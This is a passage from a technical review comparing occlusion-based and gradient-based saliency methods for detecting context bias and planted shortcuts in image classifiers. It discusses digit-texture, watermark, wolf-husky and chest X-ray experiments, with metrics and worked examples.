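But even a black background received more than 30% of the saliency, and the share was about the same when Adhikari and colleagues used noise or average values instead. They saw this in convolutional networks and transformers. A context share of 35% may therefore be barely higher than what a blank background receives.

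The floor can also differ between models, which weakens the comparison between the two ResNet-50s. Adhikari and colleagues report that the nine-class network's share was above 60% in all the conditions they tested, apparently including the black background. If so, much of its higher share can't come from using what the context shows. Subtracting each model's share on blank backgrounds from its share on the original images would make the comparison safer.

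A flat map would have a context share above 80% for objects that fill less than 20% of the image, and between 50 and 70% for objects that fill 30 to 50%. Adhikari and colleagues found about the same context share for both groups and conclude that object size does not predict reliance on context. That conclusion is also open to doubt, because equal shares differ from chance by different amounts in the two groups.

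### Why deletion scores favour deletion methods

AOPC and the sliding patch both measure how the class score changes when part of an image is covered. If both use the same non-overlapping patches and the same fill, the occlusion map's top-ranked patch is the one whose removal lowers the score most. AOPC removes that patch first when it evaluates the occlusion map, so no other map can do better at the first step.

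If the effects of the patches simply add up, the occlusion map is unbeatable at every step. After $p$ patches, the total drop is

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x^{(p)})=\sum_{k=1}^{p}S(r_k),$$

where $S(r_k)$ is the occlusion value of the $k$-th patch removed. The largest possible total comes from removing the patches in the order of their occlusion values. The test is then comparing the occlusion map with itself. Arras and colleagues likewise note that the best possible order of removal, found by brute force, is related to occlusion.

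Occlusion maps and deletion tests also share errors. If a classifier reacts to a grey square on dark water, the occlusion map marks the water as important, and a deletion test with grey squares wrongly confirms this. A gradient-based map that correctly ignored the water would get a lower score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that information in the shape of the removed pixels also strongly affects deletion scores. If a map traces a bear exactly, covering the traced area could leave the bear's silhouette visible. This is less likely with a map made of square patches.

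One experiment on ImageNet classifiers suggests how much a saliency method's score can depend on the match between method and test. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* compared RISE with a modified version, RISE+. For ResNet-50, RISE+ improved the ordinary deletion score by 14% and a deletion score with a matching modification by 25%. The modified test may simply measure map quality better, but the larger gain could also come from the modification it shares with RISE+.

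Occlusion doesn't always score highest in such comparisons. In Li and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50 and VGG16, it ranked below Grad-CAM and RISE on the insertion measure, which adds pixels instead of covering them. Redundancy can also lower its score. The sliding patch gives both halves of the watermark a value of zero, so a deletion test may not remove them until much of the image is gone.

Mass accuracy, rank accuracy and CBL avoid most of this bias because they leave the image intact. The Focus score, which Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, does too. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the target class, and measured the share of a classifier's positive saliency that fell on those two, which would be 0.5 by chance. But saliency on the snow behind a wolf counts as much as saliency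 on the wolf, so a high Focus score can't show whether the classifier uses the wolf or the snow.

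## Do occlusion methods find context bias better than gradient-based methods?

In a direct comparison on segmentation networks, grid saliency located a planted context cue far better than three gradient-based methods. Experiments on image classifiers don't show the same advantage for occlusion. Grad-CAM, which is gradient-based, helped people predict the outputs of a background-biased classifier more than an occlusion map did, and plain gradients easily found a small coloured square. The size of the cue, its texture and the resolution of the map seem to matter at least as much as whether a method uses occlusion.

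### The digit benchmark

Hoyer and colleagues filled each handwritten digit in their 64-pixel images with one texture and the upper and lower halves of the background with two others, all from a pool of 25. They cropped the textures at random places, so a texture rarely looked identical in two images.

In the biased training sets, one digit always had a particular texture behind it, sometimes in the upper half and sometimes in the lower. The benchmark covers all ten digits and five cue textures, with a strong and a weaker version of the link between digit and texture. Five random seeds for each combination make 250 training sets per version, each with 50,000 images. The models were U-Net segmentation networks.

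The gradient-based methods needed adapting because they start from a single score, while a segmentation network gives a score for every pixel. Hoyer and colleagues averaged the class score over the request mask $R$, which was the network's own outline of the digit:

$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert R\odot f_c(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}.$$

They then computed the derivative of $s$ with respect to each pixel of the image. For SmoothGrad they averaged over 25 noisy copies, and for Integrated Gradients over 25 steps from black to the full image. They took absolute values, erased the part of the map on the digit, and averaged the rest over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to match grid saliency's 4 by 4 mask.

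| Method | Share of context saliency in the biased half (CBL) | Detection of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | Above 0.9 | High for the biased digit, low for the others |
| Integrated Gradients | Slightly above 0.5 | High for the biased digit, but also for the others |
| SmoothGrad | About 0.5 | Depended on the texture |
| Plain gradient | About 0.5 | Depended on the texture |

A localisation score of 0.5 is chance, so only grid saliency reliably found the correct half. It also made the bias easy to detect, because the biased digit stood out from the other nine in the same network and a user would not need an unbiased network or test set for comparison. With Integrated Gradients, a user would have to choose a threshold that separates high scores from slightly higher ones.

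For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, some cue textures raised the context's saliency and others lowered it. Averaged over the five textures, the context's saliency for the biased digit was similar to that for the other digits. Sometimes the maps assigned more saliency to the half without the cue. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the methods' sensitivity to fine patterns. A network's first filters respond strongly to thin lines and edges, so a busy texture can probably produce large derivatives whether or not it predicts the digit. Someone checking a real dataset can't average this effect away, because the dataset's textures are fixed.

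Grid saliency kept its lead over the gradient-based methods in U-Nets built on VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 feature extractors. The amount of context saliency in the gradient maps varied with the feature extractor, even for digits without a bias.

A high localisation score is easy to achieve, though. The score depends only on which half of the background a map marks, and the boundary between the halves coincides with a boundary between the mask's cells. A score above 0.9 therefore doesn't show how well grid saliency would outline a smaller cue, such as a caption.

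### How fair the comparison was

Grid saliency maps and gradient-based maps measure different things. Grid saliency varies how much of the context is visible while keeping the digit visible. The gradient-based methods start from the whole image, and Hoyer and colleagues removed the digit from those maps only afterwards.

Suppose the digit alone gets a score of 0.60, and the cue texture raises it to 0.99. Grid saliency can raise the score by 0.39 by restoring the texture. The plain gradient measures the slope at the full image, where the score can hardly rise. If the score $s$ is a logistic function of the evidence, its slope is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.24 at a score of 0.60 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The same small change in the evidence therefore changes the score about 24 times less for the full image than for the digit alone.

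This flattening could explain weak detection, but it doesn't directly explain chance-level localisation, because it shrinks both halves of the map equally for any one output pixel. Integrated Gradients also uses darkened copies of the image, which probably have lower scores, and this may be why it responded to the bias more reliably. But it darkens the digit and the context together, so it never tests the digit without its surroundings.

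A closer match would start the path from the digit on a plain background. If $x_R = x\odot R + a\odot(1-R)$ is that image, with fill $a$, the importance of pixel $p$ would be

$$M(p)=(x-x_R)_p\int_0^1\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p}\big(x_R+\alpha(x-x_R)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The first factor is zero on the digit, so nothing has to be erased later. The values add up to $s(x)-s(x_R)$, the amount the whole context adds to the score. Hoyer and colleagues did not test this version.

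Their formula for Integrated Gradients also omits the usual multiplication by the input. With a black baseline, that multiplication turns each slope into a contribution to the score. Without it, a black pixel can get a high value even though it is the same in the image and the baseline.

Taking absolute values may have distorted the results more. It makes random negative values positive, so they no longer cancel the positive ones when averaged. For example, suppose each pixel's contribution is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the biased half and 0 in the other half.

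- Taking absolute values first gives the biased half 50.5% of the saliency, which is barely above chance.
- Averaging the signed values over 16 by 16 blocks first, and then setting negative blocks to zero, gives it about 89%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the order of two operations could account for much of the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. Hoyer and colleagues published the code that generates the images, so this should be fairly easy to check.

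A smaller difference is at the digit's edge, where a segmentation network's predictions can be unreliable. Hoyer and colleagues trimmed the request mask slightly so that grid saliency would not respond to them. They describe doing this only for grid saliency's loss, so the edge pixels may have added noise to the gradient maps.

The benchmark did not test Grad-CAM, sliding-patch occlusion or any classifier. Sliding-patch occlusion would probably have done badly, because the cue texture fills half the background and covering one patch leaves most of it visible. Grid saliency's success is therefore evidence for searching over large areas of context while keeping the object visible, but only weak evidence for occlusion maps in general.

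### Backgrounds in classifiers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared occlusion maps with five gradient-based methods by testing whether the maps helped people predict a classifier's answers. One classifier was an Inception network trained on photographs of wolves and huskies so that it relied on the background. The setup closely resembles the LIME experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but adds control groups, which that experiment lacked.

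In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs, without maps. The classifier got half the examples wrong, so being able to recognize a wolf was little help in predicting its output. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of the photograph regardless of the classifier. After filtering, 242 people remained, or about 30 per group.

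A second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape, so the useful details were features such as veins and edges. In the table, utility is accuracy over the three rounds relative to that of the group without maps, which has a utility of 1.

| Map | Wolf or husky: accuracy in the last round (%) | Wolf or husky: utility | Leaves: utility |
|---|---|---|---|
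| None | 62.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

On the wolf task, only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, helped most with this background cue. Occlusion helped less than Grad-CAM and about as much as SmoothGrad.

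On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map, while Grad-CAM and occlusion were not. These results only weakly support the natural explanation that coarse maps can point to a snowy background but not to a vein. Occlusion's utility was only 0.01 below that of Integrated Gradients, and its best round (86.1%) was better than any round with Integrated Gradients, so the two methods may hardly differ even though only one passed the significance test.

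Colin and colleagues found further support for the idea that simple maps help on the wolf task. They estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG, and the simplest maps were the most useful. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, so a map can identify pixels that matter to a classifier without helping a person tell that the cue is snow.

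Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, scored the saliency maps directly. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional classifier to tell birds from dogs. On skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, the classifier predicted the associated animal 97% of the time, which showed that it had learned the context bias.

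They compared 15 saliency methods with two versions of the right answer:

1. The first mask gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal.
2. The second multiplies the first by the method's own map for the same background without the animal.

The score was structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern and is 1 for identical images. A map of random noise scored almost zero. The table shows seven of the methods. KernelSHAP and LIME each fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs for altered images, and the other five use gradients.

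| Method | First mask | Second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identified the background cue. If so, LIME and KernelSHAP had no clear advantage, since both scored below the plain gradient on the first mask. The 15 methods did not include sliding-patch occlusion.

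VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, came second to last on the first mask but first on the second, so the choice of mask matters a lot. Variances and squares let a few pixels dominate, so these maps are probably dark over most of the background, unlike an evenly bright mask. The second mask compares a method with itself, and a program that only traced edges could do well on it because removing the animal doesn't move the edges in the background.

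These results are consistent with the digit benchmark. The plain gradient also put saliency on the context in Hoyer and colleagues' images, but it did so whether or not the context was biased. Adebayo and colleagues' scores measure whether the maps match the background. Showing that the maps respond to the bias would require the same scores for a classifier trained on birds and dogs with varied backgrounds.

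Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling each one. With plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one with a background bias. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants said the biased classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it.

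### Coloured squares and faces

Gradient-based methods seem to do much better when the cue is small and plain. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small classifier on tiny photographs of cats and dogs, with a red square on 90% of the cats and a blue one on 90% of the dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% on similar test images, but only 54% when the colours were random. It had learned almost nothing except the colours, since a model that followed them and guessed on the remaining images would score about 95%.

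For cats with red squares and dogs with blue ones, the saliency maps put nearly all the importance inside the square. When the square was green or cyan, which predicted neither animal, the maps became diffuse, so it is unlikely that the methods respond to any bright square. But Kroeger and Bindschaedler judged the maps by eye rather than scoring them.

It is also unclear whether they tested an occlusion method. Their text lists the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces parts of the input and records the change in the output. But the caption beneath the maps lists gradient times input instead of feature ablation. The experiment is good evidence that gradients can find such a cue, but it can't show whether occlusion finds it better. Schaaf and colleagues got a similar result with a planted ball, which both Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM revealed.

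A sliding patch should also find the square, provided that the patch is large enough to cover all of it.

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring cue. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. Hair is the object here, and the face is context that can reveal the person's gender. They outlined both with segmentation software and measured how much the brightest parts of each Grad-CAM map overlapped each region. In photographs that went against the bias, such as those of women who weren't blond, these parts overlapped the face much more than the hair.

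This suggests that the classifier used the face, but a coarse blob in the middle of a portrait would also cover more face than hair. Marani and colleagues chose the brightness threshold by looking at the maps, so the exact amount of overlap is less informative.

Marani and colleagues' comparison of Grad-CAM with Score-CAM comes closer to isolating the effect of gradients. Both methods combine the classifier's coarse feature maps, but Grad-CAM weights them using gradients, while Score-CAM weights them by masking the image. The researchers cropped the photographs to the regions each method highlighted, captioned the crops with a model, and used words from the captions to train a less biased classifier.

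That classifier's worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with the saliency maps and 87.8% without them. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM made little difference across a range of thresholds. So masking offered no clear benefit over gradients at the same resolution, although a classifier's accuracy after captioning and retraining is a very indirect measure of a map's quality. Judged by eye, Score-CAM marked the face somewhat better.

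### Cues that work together

A classifier may rely on a combination of cues, for example by recognising a bat from a player and a glove. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test saliency methods on such classifiers. Its images are 64 pixels wide and show a letter A or B, a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide, all in white on black. The letter can be treated as the object and the boxes as context. They chose the labels so that each classifier had to learn an exact rule, then checked on new images that it had learned the rule.

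The study tested ten methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, none of which works by covering pixels. A map counted as correct if its intersection over union with the right shapes was above 0.5.

Most methods did reasonably well on average when the rule depended on a single shape, though there were some bad failures. None reached the threshold when the rule depended on several shapes. Maps for classifiers with different rules became hard to tell apart, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them. Extra shapes in an image tended to make the maps worse even when they were irrelevant to the rule, and natural backgrounds lowered the worst-case scores further.

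We can use the rules to predict how well a sliding patch would work. Suppose the score for "yes" is 0.9 if both boxes are present and 0.1 otherwise. Covering either box lowers the score by 0.8, so both would appear at full strength in the saliency map. The opposite happened in the watermark example, where either half was enough and both got zero. The plain background also helps, because a black patch removes a box without leaving a trace.

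Another of Kim and colleagues' rules is harder for the sliding patch. If the small box is present, the answer is "yes" only if the large box is there too. If the small box is absent, the answer is "yes" for B and "no" for A. Take an image with both boxes and a B:

| Covered shape | Answer | In the occlusion map? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | – |
| Large box | No | Yes |
| Small box | Yes, because of the B | No |
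| Letter B | Yes, because of the boxes | No |

The benchmark counts both boxes as correct, so the map would miss one of them. It would still correctly show that removing the small box doesn't change this prediction. If the letter were an A, covering the small box would change the prediction to "no", and the occlusion map would show both boxes. Comparing maps for several images could therefore reveal more of the rule than any single map.

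### Cue size, texture and resolution

The size of the cue explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. One patch can hide a small coloured square, and the square's effect on the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. A texture that fills half the background spreads the same effect over about 2,000 pixels, where random variation can obscure it. The sliding patch also tends to miss such a large, redundant cue. Grid saliency is less prone to both problems because it can fade out the whole context at once while keeping the object visible.

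The cue's texture matters mainly for pixel-level gradients. A flat red square has few edges except its outline, so fine detail can't distort the saliency map much. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were unreliable on the digit backgrounds, which consist almost entirely of fine detail. Occlusion has a different weakness, because the fill adds new edges to the image.

Grad-CAM's low resolution helps to explain why it did so well on the wolves. A 7 by 7 map can't show fur or whiskers, but it can easily separate the animal from the snow. Low resolution isn't enough by itself, since the gradient maps still scored at chance after Hoyer and colleagues averaged them down to a 4 by 4 grid. Grad-CAM may have done better because it averages gradients with their signs and sets negative values to zero only at the end, so random variation can cancel out. The digit maps contained absolute values, which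 can't cancel. If this is the reason, Grad-CAM might have scored well above 0.5 on the digit benchmark.

None of these experiments compares grid saliency, a sliding patch, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on the same biased classifier. A direct comparison could plant one cue at several sizes, from a caption to the whole background, in both a smooth and a busy texture, and average every saliency map to the same grid. The sliding patch should do best when the cue fits under one patch, and worse as the cue grows. If grid saliency still scored highest on large cues when the gradient maps kept their signs, its advantage would probably come from hiding the context.

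## What happens when the bias is weak?

A context bias can be weak in two ways. The cue may be missing from many images of the class, so $P(\text{cue} \mid \text{class})$ is low, or it may also appear in images of other classes, so $P(\text{class} \mid \text{cue})$ is low. The main experiments on weak bias differ in which of these probabilities they lower, so their results are not directly comparable.

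In the weakly biased digit images of Hoyer and colleagues, the planted texture always appears behind its digit, but it also appears at random behind the others. Suppose that the ten digits are equally common and that each half of the background draws one of the 25 textures independently. Any other digit then has the texture somewhere behind it with probability $1-(24/25)^2 = 0.078$, so

$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{cue})=\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.078}\approx 0.59.$$

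Google PAIR weakened its bias the other way, by putting a watermark on half of the cats and none of the dogs. A watermark therefore always means "cat". The table compares the two designs with their strong versions, assuming equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| Training data | $P(\text{cue}\mid\text{class})$ | $P(\text{class}\mid\text{cue})$ | $P(\text{class}\mid\text{no cue})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strong bias | 1 | 1 | 0 |
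| Digits, weak bias | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Watermark on all cats | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark on half the cats | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

For the weakly biased digits, the texture raises the chance of its digit from 10% to 59%, and an image without the texture is never that digit. For the half-watermarked cats, an image with a watermark is always a cat, but the absence of a watermark only lowers the chance of a cat from 50% to 33%. A watermark's presence is therefore a useful cue for a model trained on the cats, and its absence is a much weaker one.

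The "weak" bias in the digits is still substantial, since the texture multiplies the odds of its digit by about 13.

### Grid saliency on weakly biased digits

The segmentation networks learned the weak bias, but on unbiased test images they lost less accuracy on the biased digit than networks trained with the strong bias.

Grid saliency still clearly separated the biased digit from the others, and its localisation score stayed above 0.9. Hoyer and colleagues note that a reliable threshold between biased and unbiased digits is particularly hard to set for Integrated Gradients when the bias is weak.

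Some digits lost more accuracy than others, whichever texture they were paired with, and grid saliency tended to show more context for the digits that lost more. This suggests that the method can rank weak biases by severity, but the evidence is a visual comparison of two heat maps, without a correlation coefficient.

Hoyer and colleagues compared U-Nets with three different feature extractors on weakly biased data. The VGG16 version lost the least accuracy, so the networks relied on the texture to different degrees even though the bias in the data was the same. Grid saliency still localised the texture slightly better in VGG16 than in the other two, so within this range, less reliance did not make the texture harder to locate.

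An even weaker bias could disappear from the map, because restored context has to add at least $\lambda$ per cell to the score to appear there. The benchmark includes only two bias strengths, so it can't show how weak the bias would have to be.

### Watermarks on half the cats

Google PAIR compared three classifiers, trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% or 100% of the cat images. It tested them on images of cats and dogs with and without a watermark. For each image, it squared the gradient at every pixel, took the top 0.5% of pixels, and counted how many fell inside the watermark's rectangle.

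For the 100% model, most of these pixels were inside the rectangle. The maps were a little less clear for images without a watermark, and a few missed the area completely even though the classifier had misclassified the image.

For the 50% model, the result depended much more on the image. When the model mistook a watermarked dog for a cat, most of the top pixels were in the watermark. When it mistook an unmarked cat for a dog, very few maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been.

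These maps left the corner dark, so they may have missed the reason for the error. But PAIR points out that the model may have failed on the unmarked cats because it was poorly trained, not because the watermark was missing, in which case the maps were correct.

The 0% model classified all the cats correctly, so they don't seem unusually difficult. The watermark could still have impaired training, since the 50% model had fewer unmarked cats from which to learn what a cat looks like. One could check this by training another classifier on the dogs and only the unmarked half of the cats. If it failed on the same test images, a shortage of examples would be enough to explain the errors.

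Counting only the top pixels also exaggerates the difference between strong and weak reliance. If the pixels around a cat's eyes have slightly larger gradients than those in the watermark, the watermark may get a count of zero even though its gradients are almost as large.

PAIR's demonstration shows occlusion maps only for the 0% and 100% models. The results at 50% are therefore evidence about gradient maps, and patch occlusion might do better or worse.

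### How a gradient can rank a weak cue above a strong one

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the logit for "polar bear" by adding 2 for the bear and $w$ for the snow. If $q$ is 1 when the snow is visible and 0 when it is covered, the probability is

$$p(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2+wq)}},$$

and its gradient with respect to the cue, on the full image, is $w\,p(1-p)$.

| $w$ | Drop in logit when covered | Drop in probability when covered | Gradient of the probability |
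|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.010 |

Covering the snow puts the four cases in the right order on either scale. The gradient is 3.5 times as high at $w = 0.5$ as at $w = 4$, so it ranks the weaker reliance higher. At $w = 4$, the snow adds 4 to the logit and the probability is already 0.998, so a small change in the snow hardly affects it. The gradient is also nearly the same at $w = 0.5$ and $w = 2$.

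This example shows one way a gradient map can go wrong, but not how often that happens in real classifiers. The problem goes away if the map uses the gradient of the logit, which is $w$.

It also helps to choose images in which the object contradicts the cue. Suppose the animal on the snow is a brown bear, and the bear adds $-2$ to the logit for "polar bear" instead of 2. Covering the snow then lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12 when $w = 4$, but only from 0.18 to 0.12 when $w = 0.5$. The gradients are now 0.42 and 0.07, correctly larger for the stronger bias. A similar effect may explain why PAIR's maps worked better on watermarked dogs than on unmarked cats.

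Occlusion can miss weak cues because the classifier also reacts to the patch that covers them, and this reaction doesn't shrink along with the bias. If a grey patch by itself lowers the logit by 0.3 to 0.8, depending on its position, a cue that adds 4 to the logit will still stand out, but a cue that adds 0.5 won't.

### Cues that are missing from the image

An occlusion map can't mark a cue that is missing from the image, as with the sheep that lacked the red patch, because covering part of an image can remove a cue but can't add one. When only half of the cat images have a watermark, the maps for the other half can't mark it.

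Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested classifiers that had to rely on a planted cue. They used photographs of pairs of bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered the images in one class with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Any ResNet-34 classifier that scored well above 50% had to be using the alteration.

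None of the five saliency methods consistently put all the importance in the altered area. SHAP, which estimates a region's average effect over many combinations of visible and hidden regions, did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for a random map.

The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default if there is none. They add that perturbation-based methods such as LIME can hide a watermark more easily than they can construct one.

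Gradients may have an advantage here because they measure how the score would respond to small changes in blank pixels. PAIR's maps for the 100% model generally highlighted the corner of unmarked images.

An occlusion method could introduce the cue by replacing each patch with the patch at the same position in images of another class. If half the cat images have a watermark, five chosen at random have only a 1 in 32 chance of all lacking it. This replacement would work for a watermark that stays in the corner, but not for snow, which may be anywhere in the picture.

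### Varying the share of images with the cue

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes an experiment in which a small convolutional classifier learned to distinguish dogs, ships and cars in tiny photographs. Some of the dogs in the training images had a coloured square on them, and a classifier was trained for each of 17 different shares of dogs with the square, from 0% to 100%. The test images included ships with the square and dogs without it.

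As the share of dogs with the square rose, the classifier quickly began to mistake the ships for dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the square until the share became extreme. This fits the probabilities. If a share $s$ of the dogs has the square and no other image does, an image with the square is always a dog, however small $s$ is. The absence of the square multiplies the odds of "dog" by $1-s$, which is 0.5 when the share is 50% and 0.05 when it is 95%. A test that only removes the cue could therefore miss a bias that a test that adds the cue would detect at a lower share.

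The square's importance in the maps rose too. The maps were gradient-based, so the experiment doesn't test occlusion, and they covered the training images that did most to cause errors on the ships. The curve is also based on only five ships and 50 maps for each share.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) used an occlusion map in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. They trained small "student" classifiers to copy larger ones on five kinds of wading bird. Some training images had a handwritten digit in the corner that matched the bird's class. Digits were equally common in the test images but were chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of students that learned only from the larger model's outputs. The last column gives estimated accuracy on the test images with a digit, assuming that the students did as well on the remaining images as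 they did with no digits at all.

| Student | No digits (%) | Digits on half (%) | Digits on all (%) | With a digit, in the half-and-half case (estimate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet18 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 77.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 | 35.4 |
| EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 | 53.5 |

For MobileNetV4, the estimated accuracy with 50% of training images biased is almost as low as the accuracy with 100% biased. A bias in half the training images may therefore mislead a classifier nearly as much as a bias in all of them, when the cue is present. For the small ResNet18, most of the drop in accuracy occurred only when every training image had a digit.

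When MobileNetV4 also learned to match the larger model's internal features, using SubDistill, its accuracy was 92.7% with digits on half the images and 66.9% with digits on all of them. So how much a classifier relies on the cue depends on the training method as well as the share of images that contain it.

To make the occlusion maps, Chormai and colleagues divided each image into 16 patches. They replaced the digit with one from another class and every other patch with the average ImageNet colour. In students trained only on the outputs with digits on all images, the maps mainly highlighted the digit. The maps cover only the 0% and 100% cases. The swap may also make the digit look stronger than the other patches, because it removes evidence for one class and adds evidence for another. If each digit adds $w$ to the logit of its own class, the swap changes the margin between the two classes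 by $2w$.

#### Chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested perturbation-based methods over a fuller series of bias strengths. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, adding an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images and to none of the negative ones. The artefact was a hospital tag in the corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image.

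The study compared SHAP and LIME with the gradient-based methods Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. A map's sensitivity was the fraction of the artefact's pixels that were among the brightest 10% in the map. A random map would score 0.1.

SHAP did best of the methods that work on an ordinary classifier. It was extremely good at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines, probably because one of its regions can cover a small tag completely. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation had similar scores whether or not the training data contained the artefact. These results support covering parts of the image, rather than using gradients, to find a small cue. They are weaker evidence for patch occlusion, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

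The series also provides little evidence about images in which the model relies only weakly on the artefact, because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed it. This ensures that the artefact mattered, but it excludes every image in which the artefact raised the score without changing the predicted class. At 20%, the test therefore shows whether the maps find an artefact that decided the prediction, in a model whose training data rarely contained it.

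The same rule complicates the comparison at 0%. Sun and colleagues say that a perfect method should give the artefact no importance there. But if they applied the rule at 0%, the remaining images are ones in which the artefact changed the prediction, so a correct map should highlight it.

At 100%, some results are missing because no prediction changed. This is odd because the classifiers' scores separated the two classes almost perfectly with the artefact's help. Perhaps the artefact shifted the scores without moving them across the classification threshold.

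#### The same cue with a more useful object

Zhou and colleagues kept the cue perfectly linked to the label and varied how informative the bird was. They kept each bird's original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added the cue that matched the resulting label. Only the cue predicts the label at $r = 0.5$, but by $r = 1$ the bird predicts it equally well, so the classifier can rely on either.

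To decide how much importance the cue should get, they used Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution to accuracy with and without the other features. For a nearly perfect classifier, the cue's fair share is at least

$$1.5-r.$$

It falls from 100% at $r = 0.5$ to no less than 50% at $r = 1$. In 120 classifiers, the watermark's SHAP importance clearly declined as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also followed the expected range, but only in images with the watermark. For the other alterations, such as blur, neither method showed the trend.

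They also made the cues more or less visible, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, even though the classifiers depended equally on their watermarks. Small watermarks, which people are more likely to overlook, are therefore also harder to find with the best of these methods.

#### The missing curve for occlusion

*Hide and Seek* (2026) comes close to a full curve across bias strengths. It hides whole concepts instead of patches and scores each one. As the share of images with a planted shortcut changed, the importance of the real concepts followed the classifier's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, another photograph collection. The paper mentions both 4 and 11 shares, but its reported significance levels fit only 11. The scores show which concept matters but not where in the image the evidence lies.

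Nobody seems to have published a full curve over bias strength for patch occlusion or grid saliency. A useful experiment would vary $P(\text{cue}\mid\text{class})$ and $P(\text{class}\mid\text{cue})$ separately in the same classifier. It would also need to measure the cue's actual effect on each model by adding and removing the cue, because models trained on the same data can rely on it to different degrees.

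### Averaging over many images

*ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they usually mean that it does so in any image that has one. That is a claim about many images, and averaging their saliency maps can reveal an effect too weak to see in a single map.

Suppose covering the watermark lowers the logit for "cat" by 0.5 on average, but the drop varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The effect is then too small to distinguish from this variation in a single image. Over 100 images, the standard error of the average falls to 0.1, one fifth of the effect. If only half of the images have the watermark, the average drop is 0.25, and it takes about 400 images to reach the same ratio. With 49 patches per image, this requires 19,600 runs of the classifier, plus one for each uncovered image.

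Averaging doesn't remove an effect of the cover that is the same in every image, so the average needs a comparison, such as a model trained without the bias. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes such a comparison. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance over a whole dataset, and compares the ranking with those of two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut attribute. The method accepts any kind of map, so it could use occlusion maps.

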